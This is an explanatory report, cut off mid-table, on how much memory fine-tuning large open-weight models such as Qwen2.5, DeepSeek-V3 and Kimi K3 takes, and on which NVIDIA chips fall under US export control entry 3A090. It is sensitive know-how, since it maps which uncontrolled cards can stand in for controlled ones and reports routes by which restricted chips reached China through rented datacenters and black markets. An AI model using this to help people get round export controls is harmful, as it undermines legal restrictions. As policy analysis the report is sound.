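# How much memory fine-tuning a large open-weight model takes, and whether it needs export-controlled chips

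## What a computer must hold to fine-tune a model

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained AI model on new data, for a new purpose. A hospital, for example, might fine-tune a general language model on its discharge notes. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, so anyone with a suitable computer can fine-tune it without asking the developer. The computer is usually harder to get than the parameters. The largest open-weight models have trillions of parameters, and companies normally train them on the datacenter chips that United States export controls target. Whether a particular job needs such chips, or could run on gaming cards, workstation cards and ordinary server memory, depends first on how much data the machine has to hold, which anyone can calculate from a few published numbers.

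### Parameters, tokens and precision

A language model is a very long list of numbers called parameters, or weights, most of which are arranged in large matrices. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The computer turns the tokens into numbers, multiplies these by the matrices layer after layer, and ends with a probability for every token that might come next. Developers state a model's size in parameters, so a 7B model has 7 billion and a 2.8T model has 2.8 trillion.

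The memory a parameter takes depends on its precision, the number of bits used to store it. Eight bits make a byte, so a parameter takes 4 bytes at 32 bits, 2 bytes at 16, 1 byte at 8 and half a byte at 4. The parameters of a model with 7 billion of them (a 7B model) therefore take 28 GB, 14 GB, 7 GB or 3.5 GB respectively, where a GB is a billion bytes.

Storing numbers in fewer bits saves memory but reduces accuracy. A 32-bit number carries about seven decimal digits. BF16, the 16-bit format most common in training, covers the same range of magnitudes with only two or three digits. A 4-bit number has sixteen possible codes. In MXFP4, a 4-bit format that several recent models use, these codes stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. To make such coarse values usable, every block of 32 weights shares a scaling factor, which adds a quarter of a bit per weight. Real 4-bit files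 are therefore at least 6% bigger than they would be at half a byte per weight, and more if the developer left some layers at 16 bits.

Low numerical precision harms training much more than it harms running a model, because training changes each weight by many tiny amounts. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 values are 1/128 apart, so adding 0.0001 to a weight of 1 gives 1 again after rounding, even if the addition is repeated a thousand times. Training programs therefore usually keep some numbers in 32 bits, and a model downloaded at 4 bits per parameter may need many times that much memory during training.

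### One training step

Training repeats one step hundreds or thousands of times, each time on a new batch of text. Before the first step, memory already holds the weights and the optimizer state, which consists of the values the update rule tracks for each parameter it trains. Adam, the usual rule, keeps two running averages per parameter.

In the forward pass, which comes first, the tokens go through the layers in order. The processor needs each layer's weights only while that layer computes, but the computer must keep the layer's intermediate results, called activations, for the backward pass. The activations accumulate layer by layer and peak at the end of the forward pass. The program then compares the model's predictions with the actual next tokens and reduces the difference to a single number, the loss.

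The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse. At each layer, the computer needs the layer's weights, its saved activations, and an error signal from the layer above. It uses these to compute the error signal for the layer below and a gradient for each weight being trained. The gradient is the direction and rate at which the loss changes with that weight. The computer can discard a layer's activations once it finishes that layer, while the gradients accumulate in memory.

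In the last step, the update, the optimizer uses each gradient and the stored averages to calculate a new weight and new averages. The program can then discard the gradients and begin the next batch.

*MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for training very large models on a single GPU (the graphics processor that does most AI arithmetic), divides this memory into three parts. The first is persistent state, which consists of the weights, gradients and optimizer state. It grows with the number of parameters and takes at least 12 bytes per parameter in ordinary 16-bit training with Adam. The second is activations, which grow with the number of tokens in the batch. The third is scratch space for individual operations, which is hard to predict exactly and which the paper treats as a constant.

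The GPU doesn't have to hold all of this at once. Activations are the easiest place to save memory, since the computer can discard most of them and recompute them later. MegaTrain saves them only at every few layers, then during the backward pass re-runs one block of layers at a time from the nearest saved point. This requires extra arithmetic. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, used a more elaborate scheme to train its 2.8T model, Kimi K3. According to 腾讯科技's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an explainer from Tencent's technology news desk, the training software handled each intermediate result separately, either leaving it on the GPU, moving it to the host computer's memory, compressing it to 8 bits, or dropping it and recomputing it later.

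Only the layer being computed needs its weights on the GPU, so offloading keeps the other layers' weights in cheaper storage outside the GPU. Gradients and optimizer state exist only for the parameters being trained. Freezing the model and training a small added part shrinks both to almost nothing, though the frozen weights must still be available for the forward and backward passes.

### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

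A dense model uses practically every parameter to process each token. Most of the largest open-weight models are instead mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, in which a layer contains many small sub-networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. An MoE model therefore has both a total parameter count and a much smaller count of parameters that are active for any one token.

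Kimi K3 is an extreme case. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 2.8T total parameters, of which 104B are active. Of the model's 93 layers, 92 have two shared experts and 896 routed experts, and the router picks 16 of the routed experts for each token. If each routed expert has the usual three matrices, with the card's dimensions of 3,584 by 3,072, it contains about 33 million parameters. Together the routed experts would then hold 2.72T parameters, or roughly 98% of the model. Each token uses about 49B of these. The other 55B or so active parameters are in attention, the shared experts and other parts that run for every token.

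The memory needed for training depends on K3's total parameters, not just the active 104B, because different tokens go to different experts. If K3's router spread its choices evenly, the expected number of unused experts in a layer after 500 tokens would be about 0.1 out of 896. Real routers are less even, but a training batch usually has thousands of tokens, so nearly every expert is used at nearly every step. All the experts must therefore be stored where the processor can reach them quickly. Full fine-tuning, which may change every parameter, also requires gradients and optimizer state for all of them.

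The amount of arithmetic depends mainly on the number of active parameters. Each one takes about one multiplication and one addition per token in the forward pass, and around twice that in the backward pass. Attention adds some work that grows with the length of the text. A model can need less arithmetic than another but more memory. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b activates 5.1B parameters per token, so it takes less arithmetic per token than a dense 7B model, but its weights fill about 17 times as much memory at equal precision.

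This imbalance suits machines with a modest GPU and a lot of ordinary memory. LMSYS's *Accelerating Hybrid Inference in SGLang with KTransformers CPU Kernels* (2025) describes software that runs attention and the shared experts on the GPU and leaves most of the other experts to the CPU. Running a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671B) this way typically takes 500 GB or more of server memory, and training adds gradients, optimizer state and activations.

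### Memory tiers and the links between them

A training machine can hold all this in GPU memory, host memory or solid-state disks. GPU memory is fast and small. Most datacenter chips use HBM, which is stacked memory packaged beside the processor, while gaming and workstation cards use GDDR. Host memory is the computer's ordinary RAM. Solid-state disks are the largest and slowest of the three. Data normally travels from host to GPU over PCIe, the standard connection for expansion cards, but a few NVIDIA products use the company's much faster NVLink.

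The figures below come from Yuan and colleagues, except for the gaming card's. The last column gives the calculated time to move 144 GB, the size of a 72B model's 16-bit weights, once at the stated speed.

| Tier or link | Typical capacity | Bandwidth | Time for 144 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM on an NVIDIA H200 | 141 GB | 4,800 GB/s | 0.03 s |
| GDDR on an RTX 5090 gaming card | 32 GB | about 1,800 GB/s | 0.08 s |
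| Host memory, DDR5 server | 2–4 TB | about 200 GB/s | 0.7 s |
| Solid-state disk | 10 TB or more | 5–14 GB/s | 10–29 s |
| NVLink-C2C (inside NVIDIA's GH200) | – | 900 GB/s, both directions together | 0.3 s one way |
| PCIe Gen5, 16 lanes | – | 128 GB/s, both directions together | 2.3 s one way |
| PCIe Gen4, 16 lanes | – | about 26 GB/s one way in practice | 5.5 s |

The weights of a 72B model at 16 bits take up 144 GB, 3 GB more than fits in the memory of an H200, one of the larger datacenter chips. Fine-tuning also needs memory for gradients and activations. A server's host memory could hold more than ten copies of the weights, and it is cheaper per GB. Yuan and colleagues put HBM, the type of memory on the H200, at about $20 per GB, server DDR5 at $5–12 and disk at around 10 cents.

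The main obstacle is the link between host memory and the GPU. Over PCIe, this link is the slowest part of the route that weights take from host memory to the GPU. The GH200 packages a processor, 480 GB of host memory and a GPU together, and connects them with NVLink-C2C, which has about seven times the bandwidth of PCIe Gen5, so results from a GH200 don't apply to an ordinary server. Even the H200 machine in the MegaTrain experiments had the older Gen4 connection. A slow link slows training less when the batch is large, because one transfer of a layer's weights serves every token in the batch.

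NVLink also connects GPUs to one another inside datacenter servers. Current gaming cards lack it, so cards in the same machine have to exchange data over PCIe.

### The example models

The table uses eight models as examples, from one that fits on a gaming card to one whose 4-bit weights would fill ten H200s. The four smallest are dense models from the Qwen2.5 family of the Chinese company Alibaba. For Kimi K2.5, the total and active parameter counts come from NVIDIA's *moonshotai kimi k2 5* (2026), and the released precision comes from a copy of Moonshot's model card at the hosting company FriendliAI. The sizes come from the models' names, which are slightly rounded (gpt-oss-120b has about 117B parameters). The two right-hand columns show the memory needed for the weights alone, at 2 bytes and half a byte per parameter.

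| Model | Type | Total parameters | Active per token | Released precision | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | dense | 7B | 7B | 16-bit | 14 GB | 3.5 GB |
| Qwen2.5-14B | dense | 14B | 14B | 16-bit | 28 GB | 7 GB |
| Qwen2.5-32B | dense | 32B | 32B | 16-bit | 64 GB | 16 GB |
| Qwen2.5-72B | dense | 72B | 72B | 16-bit | 144 GB | 36 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b | MoE | 120B | 5.1B | mostly 4-bit (MXFP4) | 240 GB | 60 GB |
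| DeepSeek-V3 | MoE | 671B | 37B | 8-bit | 1,342 GB | 336 GB |
| Kimi K2.5 | MoE | 1T | 32B | 4-bit (INT4) | 2,000 GB | 500 GB |
| Kimi K3 | MoE | 2.8T | 104B | 4-bit (MXFP4) | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB |

The precision at which a developer releases a model determines the size of the download. If the developer releases it only at 4 bits, the public has no more precise version. Moonshot trained K3 for its 4-bit format from the supervised fine-tuning stage onward. Someone who wants to train K3 at 16 bits can expand the files to 5.6 TB, but this adds no information to the weights.

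Several of these models have newer rivals. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to K3, in November 2026. It is K3 with further training and some changed attention layers. It has the same total and active parameter counts, according to 问舟 (2026) in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report on the Chinese site IT Home, so every memory figure for K3's weights also applies to it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the French company Mistral published the model's weights at the end of October. Large 4 is as big as Kimi K2.5 but needs about 50% more arithmetic per token, with 49B active parameters according to Franzen (2026) in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output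 model*.

DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, from September 2026, is smaller than its earlier flagship, V4-Pro. It has 552B parameters, of which 8B are active for each token it reads and 16B for each token it writes. DeepSeek (2026) reports better benchmark results for it than for V4-Pro. The Beijing newspaper 新京报 gives V4's total as 1.6T parameters in *月之暗面发布2.8万亿参数模型Kimi K3* (2026). If those benchmark results carry over to the task at hand, someone choosing a model to adapt in late 2026 could get more capability with about a third of the memory. The biggest model on the list is therefore useful as an upper bound on memory, but most people probably won't want to fine-tune it.

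### The analyst's question

Whether fine-tuning needs a chip that requires a US export licence depends on the model, the purpose and the destination country. The first step is to classify the chips. US rules classify a chip mainly by how fast it computes, so a card with plenty of memory may or may not be controlled. The next step is to calculate the memory needed for full fine-tuning, and then for methods that save memory by freezing the model and training a small addition. Those methods help only if they can do what the user wants, so that needs checking before anyone matches the job to gaming cards, workstations, server memory or disk. The last step is to calculate the running time, because a job that fits in memory may still take years. Datacenter chips are unavoidable only for jobs that fail on uncontrolled hardware after all these steps.

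## Working out which chips are export-controlled

Whether an AI chip needs a US export licence depends mainly on entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, which covers goods whose export the United States restricts. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is in charge of the list. This report uses the wording from BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which republished the whole entry to correct its licence table. The entry also applies to chips that factories in Taiwan make for NVIDIA, because US export rules extend to many foreign products made with American technology.

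### What entry 3A090 covers

The entry's main measure is total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak arithmetic speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it multiplies. The other is performance density, TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. The density measure applies to small, efficient chips that someone could buy in large numbers instead of a few big ones. A chip falls under the entry if it meets both conditions in any row of this table.

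| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Note 2 to the entry excludes many of these chips. It exempts any chip with a TPP below 4,800 that its maker doesn't design or market for datacenters. The only threshold that matters for gaming and workstation cards is therefore a TPP of 4,800, while all four rows apply to datacenter chips.

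Nearly identical products can be classified differently. NVIDIA's RTX A6000 workstation card and its A40 datacenter card use the same chip design, and both have 48 GB of memory. The A40 has a TPP of about 2,395 and a density of about 3.8, so it falls under 3A090.b.2. The A6000 is slightly faster, but Note 2 excludes it as long as it counts as a workstation product. The note depends on how the maker designs and markets the chip, so installing gaming cards in a server room doesn't seem to change their classification.

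The limits also apply to each chip separately, because the formula adds up the processing units on one chip, not across all the chips in a machine. Four cards with a TPP of 4,700 each are all below 4,800, even though together they far exceed an A100, the datacenter chip NVIDIA introduced in 2020. Complete computers have their own entry, 4A090, but Note 4 excludes a computer that would be covered only because of a chip that Note 2 excludes. A workstation full of uncontrolled cards is therefore also outside these entries.

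Under Note 1, chip factories and packaging companies must presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a and that its designer intends it for datacenters, unless they can show otherwise, for example with a datasheet from an approved designer. The presumption doesn't apply to anyone else, so a distributor who ships finished graphics cards can use the table and Note 2 directly.

### Calculating TPP from a datasheet

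The official formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add computations per second, in trillions. Datasheets usually count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, so the figure they print, in TOPS or TFLOPS, already includes the 2. In practice, TPP is the datasheet's figure times the number of bits. A chip reaches 4,800 with 300 TFLOPS at 16 bits or 600 TOPS at 8 bits.

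The entry requires the figure for dense matrices, where the chip performs every multiplication. The most common mistake is to use the figure for sparse matrices, which NVIDIA often advertises. Recent NVIDIA chips can skip half of the multiplications if the weights have zeros in a particular pattern, so their sparse figure is twice the dense one.

NVIDIA's datasheet for the H100, for example, gives 3,958 TFLOPS at 8 bits with sparsity. The calculation has three steps:

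1. Halve the sparse figure to get the dense one: 3,958 / 2 = 1,979.
2. Multiply by the bit length: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.
3. Repeat for the other precisions and keep the highest result. At 16 bits, the dense figure is 989.5, and 989.5 × 16 is again 15,832.

The results usually agree because halving the number of bits doubles the speed on most of these chips. Skipping the first step would give 31,664 for the H100. That wouldn't change its status, but the same mistake would change the status of some other chips. NVIDIA advertises the RTX 5090D, a gaming card for the Chinese market, with 2,375 "AI TOPS", a sparse 4-bit figure. Multiplying this by 4 gives 9,500, almost twice the limit. The dense figure, 1,187.5, gives 4,750, just under the limit.

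The A100 and the older cards are simpler, because NVIDIA publishes dense 16-bit figures for them. The A100 reaches 312 TFLOPS, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The RTX 3090, a gaming card, reaches 142 TFLOPS, so its TPP is 142 × 16 = 2,272. Its density is about 3.6, which would put it in 3A090.b.2 if NVIDIA sold it for datacenters.

The table applies the same method to the other cards, using NVIDIA's published specifications. The H20 is a datacenter chip that NVIDIA designed for China. The RTX 6000D is a China version of the RTX PRO 6000 workstation card. NVIDIA has published much less about the RTX 6000D, so its memory figures come from press reports.

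| Chip | Dense peak × bits | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Status under 3A090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (SXM version) | 989.5 × 16 | 15,832 | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | controlled |
| A100 (80 GB version) | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 80 GB | about 2,000 GB/s | controlled |
| H20 | 148 × 16 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4,000 GB/s | outside, but see below |
| RTX 3090 | 142 × 16 | 2,272 | 24 GB | 936 GB/s | outside (Note 2) |
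| RTX A6000 | 154.8 × 16 | 2,477 | 48 GB | 768 GB/s | outside (Note 2) |
| RTX 4090 | 330.3 × 16 | 5,285 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s | controlled, exceptions possible |
| RTX 4090D | 294 × 16 | about 4,700 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s | outside (Note 2) |
| RTX 5090 | 1,676 × 4 | 6,704 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | controlled, exceptions possible |
| RTX 5090D | 1,187.5 × 4 | 4,750 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | outside (Note 2), but see below |
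| RTX 5090D V2 | 1,187.5 × 4 | 4,750 | 24 GB | 1,344 GB/s | outside (Note 2) |
| RTX PRO 5000 | about 1,050 × 4 | about 4,200 | 48 or 72 GB | 1,344 GB/s | outside (Note 2) |
| RTX PRO 6000 | about 2,000 × 4 | about 8,000 | 96 GB | 1,792 GB/s | controlled, exceptions possible for the workstation version |
| RTX 6000D | no reliable figure | unknown | 84 GB | 1,398 GB/s | depends on TPP and marketing |

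If the RTX 6000D is really outside 3A090, its TPP must be below a limit that depends on how NVIDIA markets the card. The chip in the RTX PRO 6000 has an area of about 750 square millimetres. If the RTX 6000D uses the same chip and NVIDIA markets it for servers, its TPP must be below 2,400, because at 2,400 or more the chip would fall under 3A090.b.1. If NVIDIA markets it only for workstations, its TPP only has to be below 4,800.

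TPP is a poor guide to training speed. The formula uses the highest speed a maker claims, which for NVIDIA's gaming cards is the speed when the chip adds up its products in 16-bit precision. Training programs normally add them up in 32-bit precision, which halves the speed of gaming cards. The RTX A6000 doesn't slow down in this way, so its peak speed in ordinary 16-bit training is about twice the RTX 3090's (155 against 71 TFLOPS), although its TPP is only 9% higher.

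### Gaming cards above the limit

The RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 are ordinary gaming cards, but both are above the 4,800 threshold. Research on cheap fine-tuning often treats "consumer hardware" as the opposite of restricted hardware. An experiment on an RTX 4090 shows that 24 GB of GPU memory is enough for the job, but because the 4090 is a controlled chip, the experiment doesn't by itself show that uncontrolled chips suffice.

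The RTX 4090D has the same memory capacity and bandwidth as the RTX 4090 and about 11% less peak arithmetic throughput, so a job that fits on a 4090 should also fit on a 4090D and take at most around 12% longer. Results from an RTX 5090 are harder to apply to the RTX 5090D V2, which has only 24 GB of memory and 29% lower rated arithmetic throughput. A job that fills the 5090's 32 GB won't fit on the 5090D V2 without changes.

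A licence exception lets an exporter ship a controlled item without applying for a licence, if the shipment meets certain conditions. Two exceptions cover chips with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more that aren't designed or marketed for datacenters, such as the RTX 4090, and datacenter chips in paragraph .b, such as the A40. An H100 qualifies for neither. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) created the first, Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), in the same rule that gave paragraphs .a and .b their present form. To use NAC for China, the exporter has to notify BIS beforehand, and BIS can refuse. The second, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), covers other restricted destinations and doesn't require notice.

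The exceptions make it possible for an RTX 4090 to reach a Chinese buyer legally without a licence, but they don't guarantee it. NVIDIA responded to the 2023 rule by releasing the slower 4090D.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a broad rule that took effect in November 2026, probably left the TPP limits, Note 2, and licence exceptions NAC and ACA unchanged. Neither the bureau's summary of the rule nor the list of main changes in a law firm's analysis, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), mentions changes to them. But the rule did amend the parts of the regulations that contain them, and it removed several other licence exceptions, so anyone classifying an actual shipment should check the current text.

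### Memory in the rules

The amount of memory on a card doesn't affect its status under paragraphs .a and .b, which measure arithmetic performance and silicon area. The RTX PRO 5000 comes with up to 72 GB and is outside the entry, while the RTX 4090 has 24 GB and is inside it. For fine-tuning, memory is probably the most important thing the entry doesn't measure, because a job that runs out of memory on one card may well fit on a slower, uncontrolled card that has more.

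Paragraph .c covers memory only if it is HBM shipped separately from a processor. It applies to memory that delivers more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre of its package. The GDDR chips on an RTX 5090 fall below that limit, since each delivers about 112 GB/s from a package of around 170 square millimetres, or roughly 0.7 GB/s per square millimetre. Ordinary server memory is far slower. HBM packaged with a processor is exempt from paragraph .c because the processor determines the product's classification.

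The first version of the entry, from October 2022, covered only chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but had slower connections. The 2023 rule dropped the connection test, so the A800 and H800 became controlled too.

NVIDIA then designed the H20 around the new limits. Its TPP of 2,368 is just under 2,400, and its density of about 2.9 is under 3.2, so it falls outside every row of the table even though it is a datacenter chip. It has only 15% of the H100's peak arithmetic speed, but 20% more memory and 19% more memory bandwidth. That makes it good for running models, because generating text one token at a time requires reading all the active weights from memory for each token, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic.

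The US government closed this gap by letter. NVIDIA told investors in April 2025 that it now needed a licence to send China the H20, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or its connection speed. The Financial Times reported the same month that Intel had told its Chinese customers that a chip needed a licence if it had at least 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth, 1,100 GB/s of input and output bandwidth, or 1,700 GB/s of the two combined. Such letters bind the companies that receive them but didn't change the text of 3A090, so a company may need a licence to sell China a chip that 3A090 doesn't cover.

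NVIDIA's next cards for China fit these limits closely. The RTX 5090D originally had the same 1,792 GB/s of memory bandwidth as the RTX 5090, but in August 2025 NVIDIA replaced it with the V2, which has 1,344 GB/s. The RTX 6000D reportedly has 1,398 GB/s, which is 2 GB/s under the limit.

Cutting the bandwidth also cut the memory capacity, because each GDDR7 chip connects to the processor through its own 32 data lines. The RTX 5090D has 512 lines, enough for sixteen 2 GB chips, or 32 GB. The V2 has 384 lines, enough for twelve chips, or 24 GB. The RTX 6000D has seven-eighths of the RTX PRO 6000's memory (84 GB instead of 96 GB), which is consistent with fourteen 32-line connections instead of sixteen.

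A bandwidth limit doesn't have to reduce capacity this much, though. The RTX PRO 5000 has the same 384 lines and 1,344 GB/s as the V2, but up to three times as much memory. NVIDIA fits the extra memory by attaching two memory chips to each connection and using larger chips. The V2 has 24 GB because of how NVIDIA chose to build it, not because a US rule limits memory capacity.

The bandwidth limit also affects fine-tuning less than running a model. In training, each read of a layer's weights is used for the whole batch, so arithmetic is more often the bottleneck. For fine-tuning, the lost 8 GB of memory may matter more than the lost 448 GB/s of bandwidth.

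### How BIS judges licence applications for China

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a bandwidth limit to the published regulations with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule changed how BIS reviews licence applications, but not which chips need a licence. BIS previously reviewed applications for China with a presumption of denial, meaning it would normally refuse them. It now reviews them case by case when the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s.

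The rule names the NVIDIA H200 and the AMD MI325X as examples, and the limits seem to have been chosen so that both chips fall below them. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. NVIDIA's newer B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of around 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000 GB/s. Every chip in the long table above with a known TPP is below both limits.

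Total memory bandwidth includes both HBM and GDDR. It excludes memory that the chip reaches over an interconnect if the exporter already counts that speed as interconnect bandwidth, so ordinary host memory behind a PCIe slot isn't included. Even this rule, which considers memory, limits its bandwidth and not its capacity, although the applicant must report how much memory shares a package with the chip and a testing laboratory must confirm the number.

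To meet the conditions, the product must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The exporter has to show that the sale won't delay orders from American customers, and that the total TPP of this product sent to China is no more than 50% of what the exporter has shipped for use in the United States. An independent US laboratory must test every shipment, although it may test only a sample from a batch. The exporter must also confirm that the chips aren't for military use and name any remote users from China or seven other listed places.

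One licence condition applies if the Chinese buyer rents out the chips. The exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will transfer weights trained on the chips to users the licence application didn't disclose, unless BIS authorizes it. Someone who fine-tuned an open-weight model on rented, licensed H200s in China would apparently need permission before publishing the weights.

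The easier review covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes it will deny licenses for shipments to China from third countries, and for shipments to the foreign offices and datacenters of Chinese companies.

### The rule of November 19, 2026

The November rule changed where a controlled chip needs a licence and who may use it remotely. Its text refers to the same chips as "Super Intelligence" or "SI" semiconductors, because an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in government documents.

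The rule restored an earlier set of country-based licence requirements for shipments. BIS sorts countries into groups, and controlled chips need a licence for three of them: D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology concerns) and D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo, including China). Macau has the same restrictions as D:5. The rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that someone will pass the chips on. US-headquartered companies are exempt in these five countries if the exporter files reports. Entities with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China still need a licence wherever they are.

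The rule also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which BIS never enforced. The Diffusion Rule would have required a licence for the fastest chips worldwide. It would also have controlled the weights of some advanced closed AI models, but not open-weight models. A German company can now buy H100s for its own use without needing a licence because of its location.

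The bigger change concerns remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the export rules, according to another law firm's analysis, Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy an H100 could therefore rent one in Malaysia. The new rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the limits on shipments in this way, according to the BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

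Exporters now need a licence if they know that controlled chips will go to a datacenter, anywhere in the world, that gives "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The requirement also applies when a datacenter takes on such customers after receiving the chips. Datacenters that already served them on November 19, 2026 have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose which products or posts users see.

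"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, or about 758 H100s. The aggregate is the sum of the TPP of the chips that the customers can use. According to Morrison Foerster, the limit applies to a single datacenter or to several linked ones together. Datacenters are linked if they share resources, balance their workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, so an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting one cluster between two buildings.

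It is still not entirely clear whether the limit applies to each customer separately or to all of them together. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes it in one passage as a limit on access for "an entity" headquartered in the listed places, and in another as a limit on access for "companies". If two unrelated Chinese firms each rent 7,000,000 TPP from the same datacenter, neither exceeds a per-customer limit, but the datacenter exceeds a combined limit by 2,000,000 TPP.

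Another difficulty is that the rule refers to a volume of computing power, but TPP measures speed. Under a literal reading, a customer who rents 13,000,000 TPP for one day is over the limit and one who rents 11,000,000 TPP for a year is not, even though the second customer gets about 300 times as much computation.

The licence requirement applies to chips under 3A090.a and .b and to equipment that contains them, so it covers a datacenter full of RTX 4090s but not one with only RTX 4090Ds. If a datacenter has both, the 12,000,000 limit alone doesn't establish whether the uncontrolled cards count toward the total. Morrison Foerster advise companies to send BIS comments on the limit and how the total is calculated. The comment period runs until January 19, 2027, so these details may change.

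### Controlled chips and unobtainable chips

Exporting a controlled chip requires permission, but many of these chips have reached Chinese users anyway. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia* reports that Megaspeed International built datacenters in Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of NVIDIA chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted NVIDIA chips have reached China, according to a second-hand summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). An eight-chip H100 server draws around 10 kilowatts, so if the estimate is right, that is probably around a million chips. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, gave a black-market price of $2.8 million for a rack of B300s and reported that the cards NVIDIA can legally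 sell to China were running short. Someone in China may therefore find an uncontrolled card hard to buy, or may already have access to a controlled one.

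## Computing the memory for full fine-tuning

The usual estimate for full fine-tuning is 16 bytes of memory per parameter, eight times the size of the 16-bit weights. Activations take additional memory.

### The 16-byte estimate

Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) made this estimate in *ZeRO* to explain why a 1.5B-parameter model with only 3 GB of weights couldn't be trained on a 32 GB GPU. They assumed mixed-precision training, in which the GPU runs the forward and backward passes on 16-bit numbers while the optimizer works in 32 bits.

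| Item | Precision | Bytes per parameter | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working weights | 16-bit | 2 | forward and backward passes |
| Gradients | 16-bit | 2 | input to the optimizer |
| Master weights | 32-bit | 4 | the copy that receives the updates |
| Adam's average of the gradients (m) | 32-bit | 4 | direction of the update |
| Adam's average of the squared gradients (v) | 32-bit | 4 | size of the update |
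| Total | | 16 | |

For the 1.5B model, this comes to 24 GB. That leaves 8 GB of the GPU's memory for activations, but they took about 60 GB with 32 sequences of 1,000 tokens each.

Adam uses the two averages as follows. For a weight w with gradient g, each step computes

m = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v = β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w = w − η × m / (√v + ε)

Here η is the learning rate, β₁ and β₂ are usually about 0.9 and 0.999, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. (The full rule also corrects both averages during the first steps.) Averaging the gradients smooths out the differences between batches. Dividing by √v makes the steps smaller for weights whose gradients are usually large, so one learning rate can work for the whole model.

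The 32-bit master weights keep small updates that BF16 would round away. If training adds 0.0001 to a weight of 1 a thousand times, the master copy reaches 1.1, and the program rounds this to a BF16 working weight of about 1.10.

Recent work still uses this estimate, including *SlideDP* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for fine-tuning on several GPUs. The 12-byte minimum (2 + 2 + 8) that Yuan and colleagues give is lower because it leaves out the master weights. For a 70B model, that is 840 GB instead of 1,120 GB. A program can save this memory by updating the 16-bit weights directly, but it then loses the smallest updates unless it also uses something like stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that small updates survive on average.

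A figure of 12 bytes per parameter can mean either the total or only the optimizer's share of a 16-byte total. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) uses it for the optimizer's share, which consists of the master weights and the two averages.

Some programs need more than 16 bytes per parameter. Many add up gradients in 32 bits, and those that also store separate 16-bit weights need 2 + 4 + 12 = 18 bytes. For ordinary Adam, the range is 12 to 18 bytes, and 16 is a good central estimate in most cases.

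### Totals for the example models

The table applies the estimate to all eight models, leaving out activations. The last column gives the smallest number of 80 GB chips (such as the A100 or H100) whose combined memory would hold the 16-byte total.

| Model | At 12 bytes | At 16 bytes | 80 GB chips for 16 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84 GB | 112 GB | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 168 GB | 224 GB | 3 |
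| Qwen2.5-32B | 384 GB | 512 GB | 7 |
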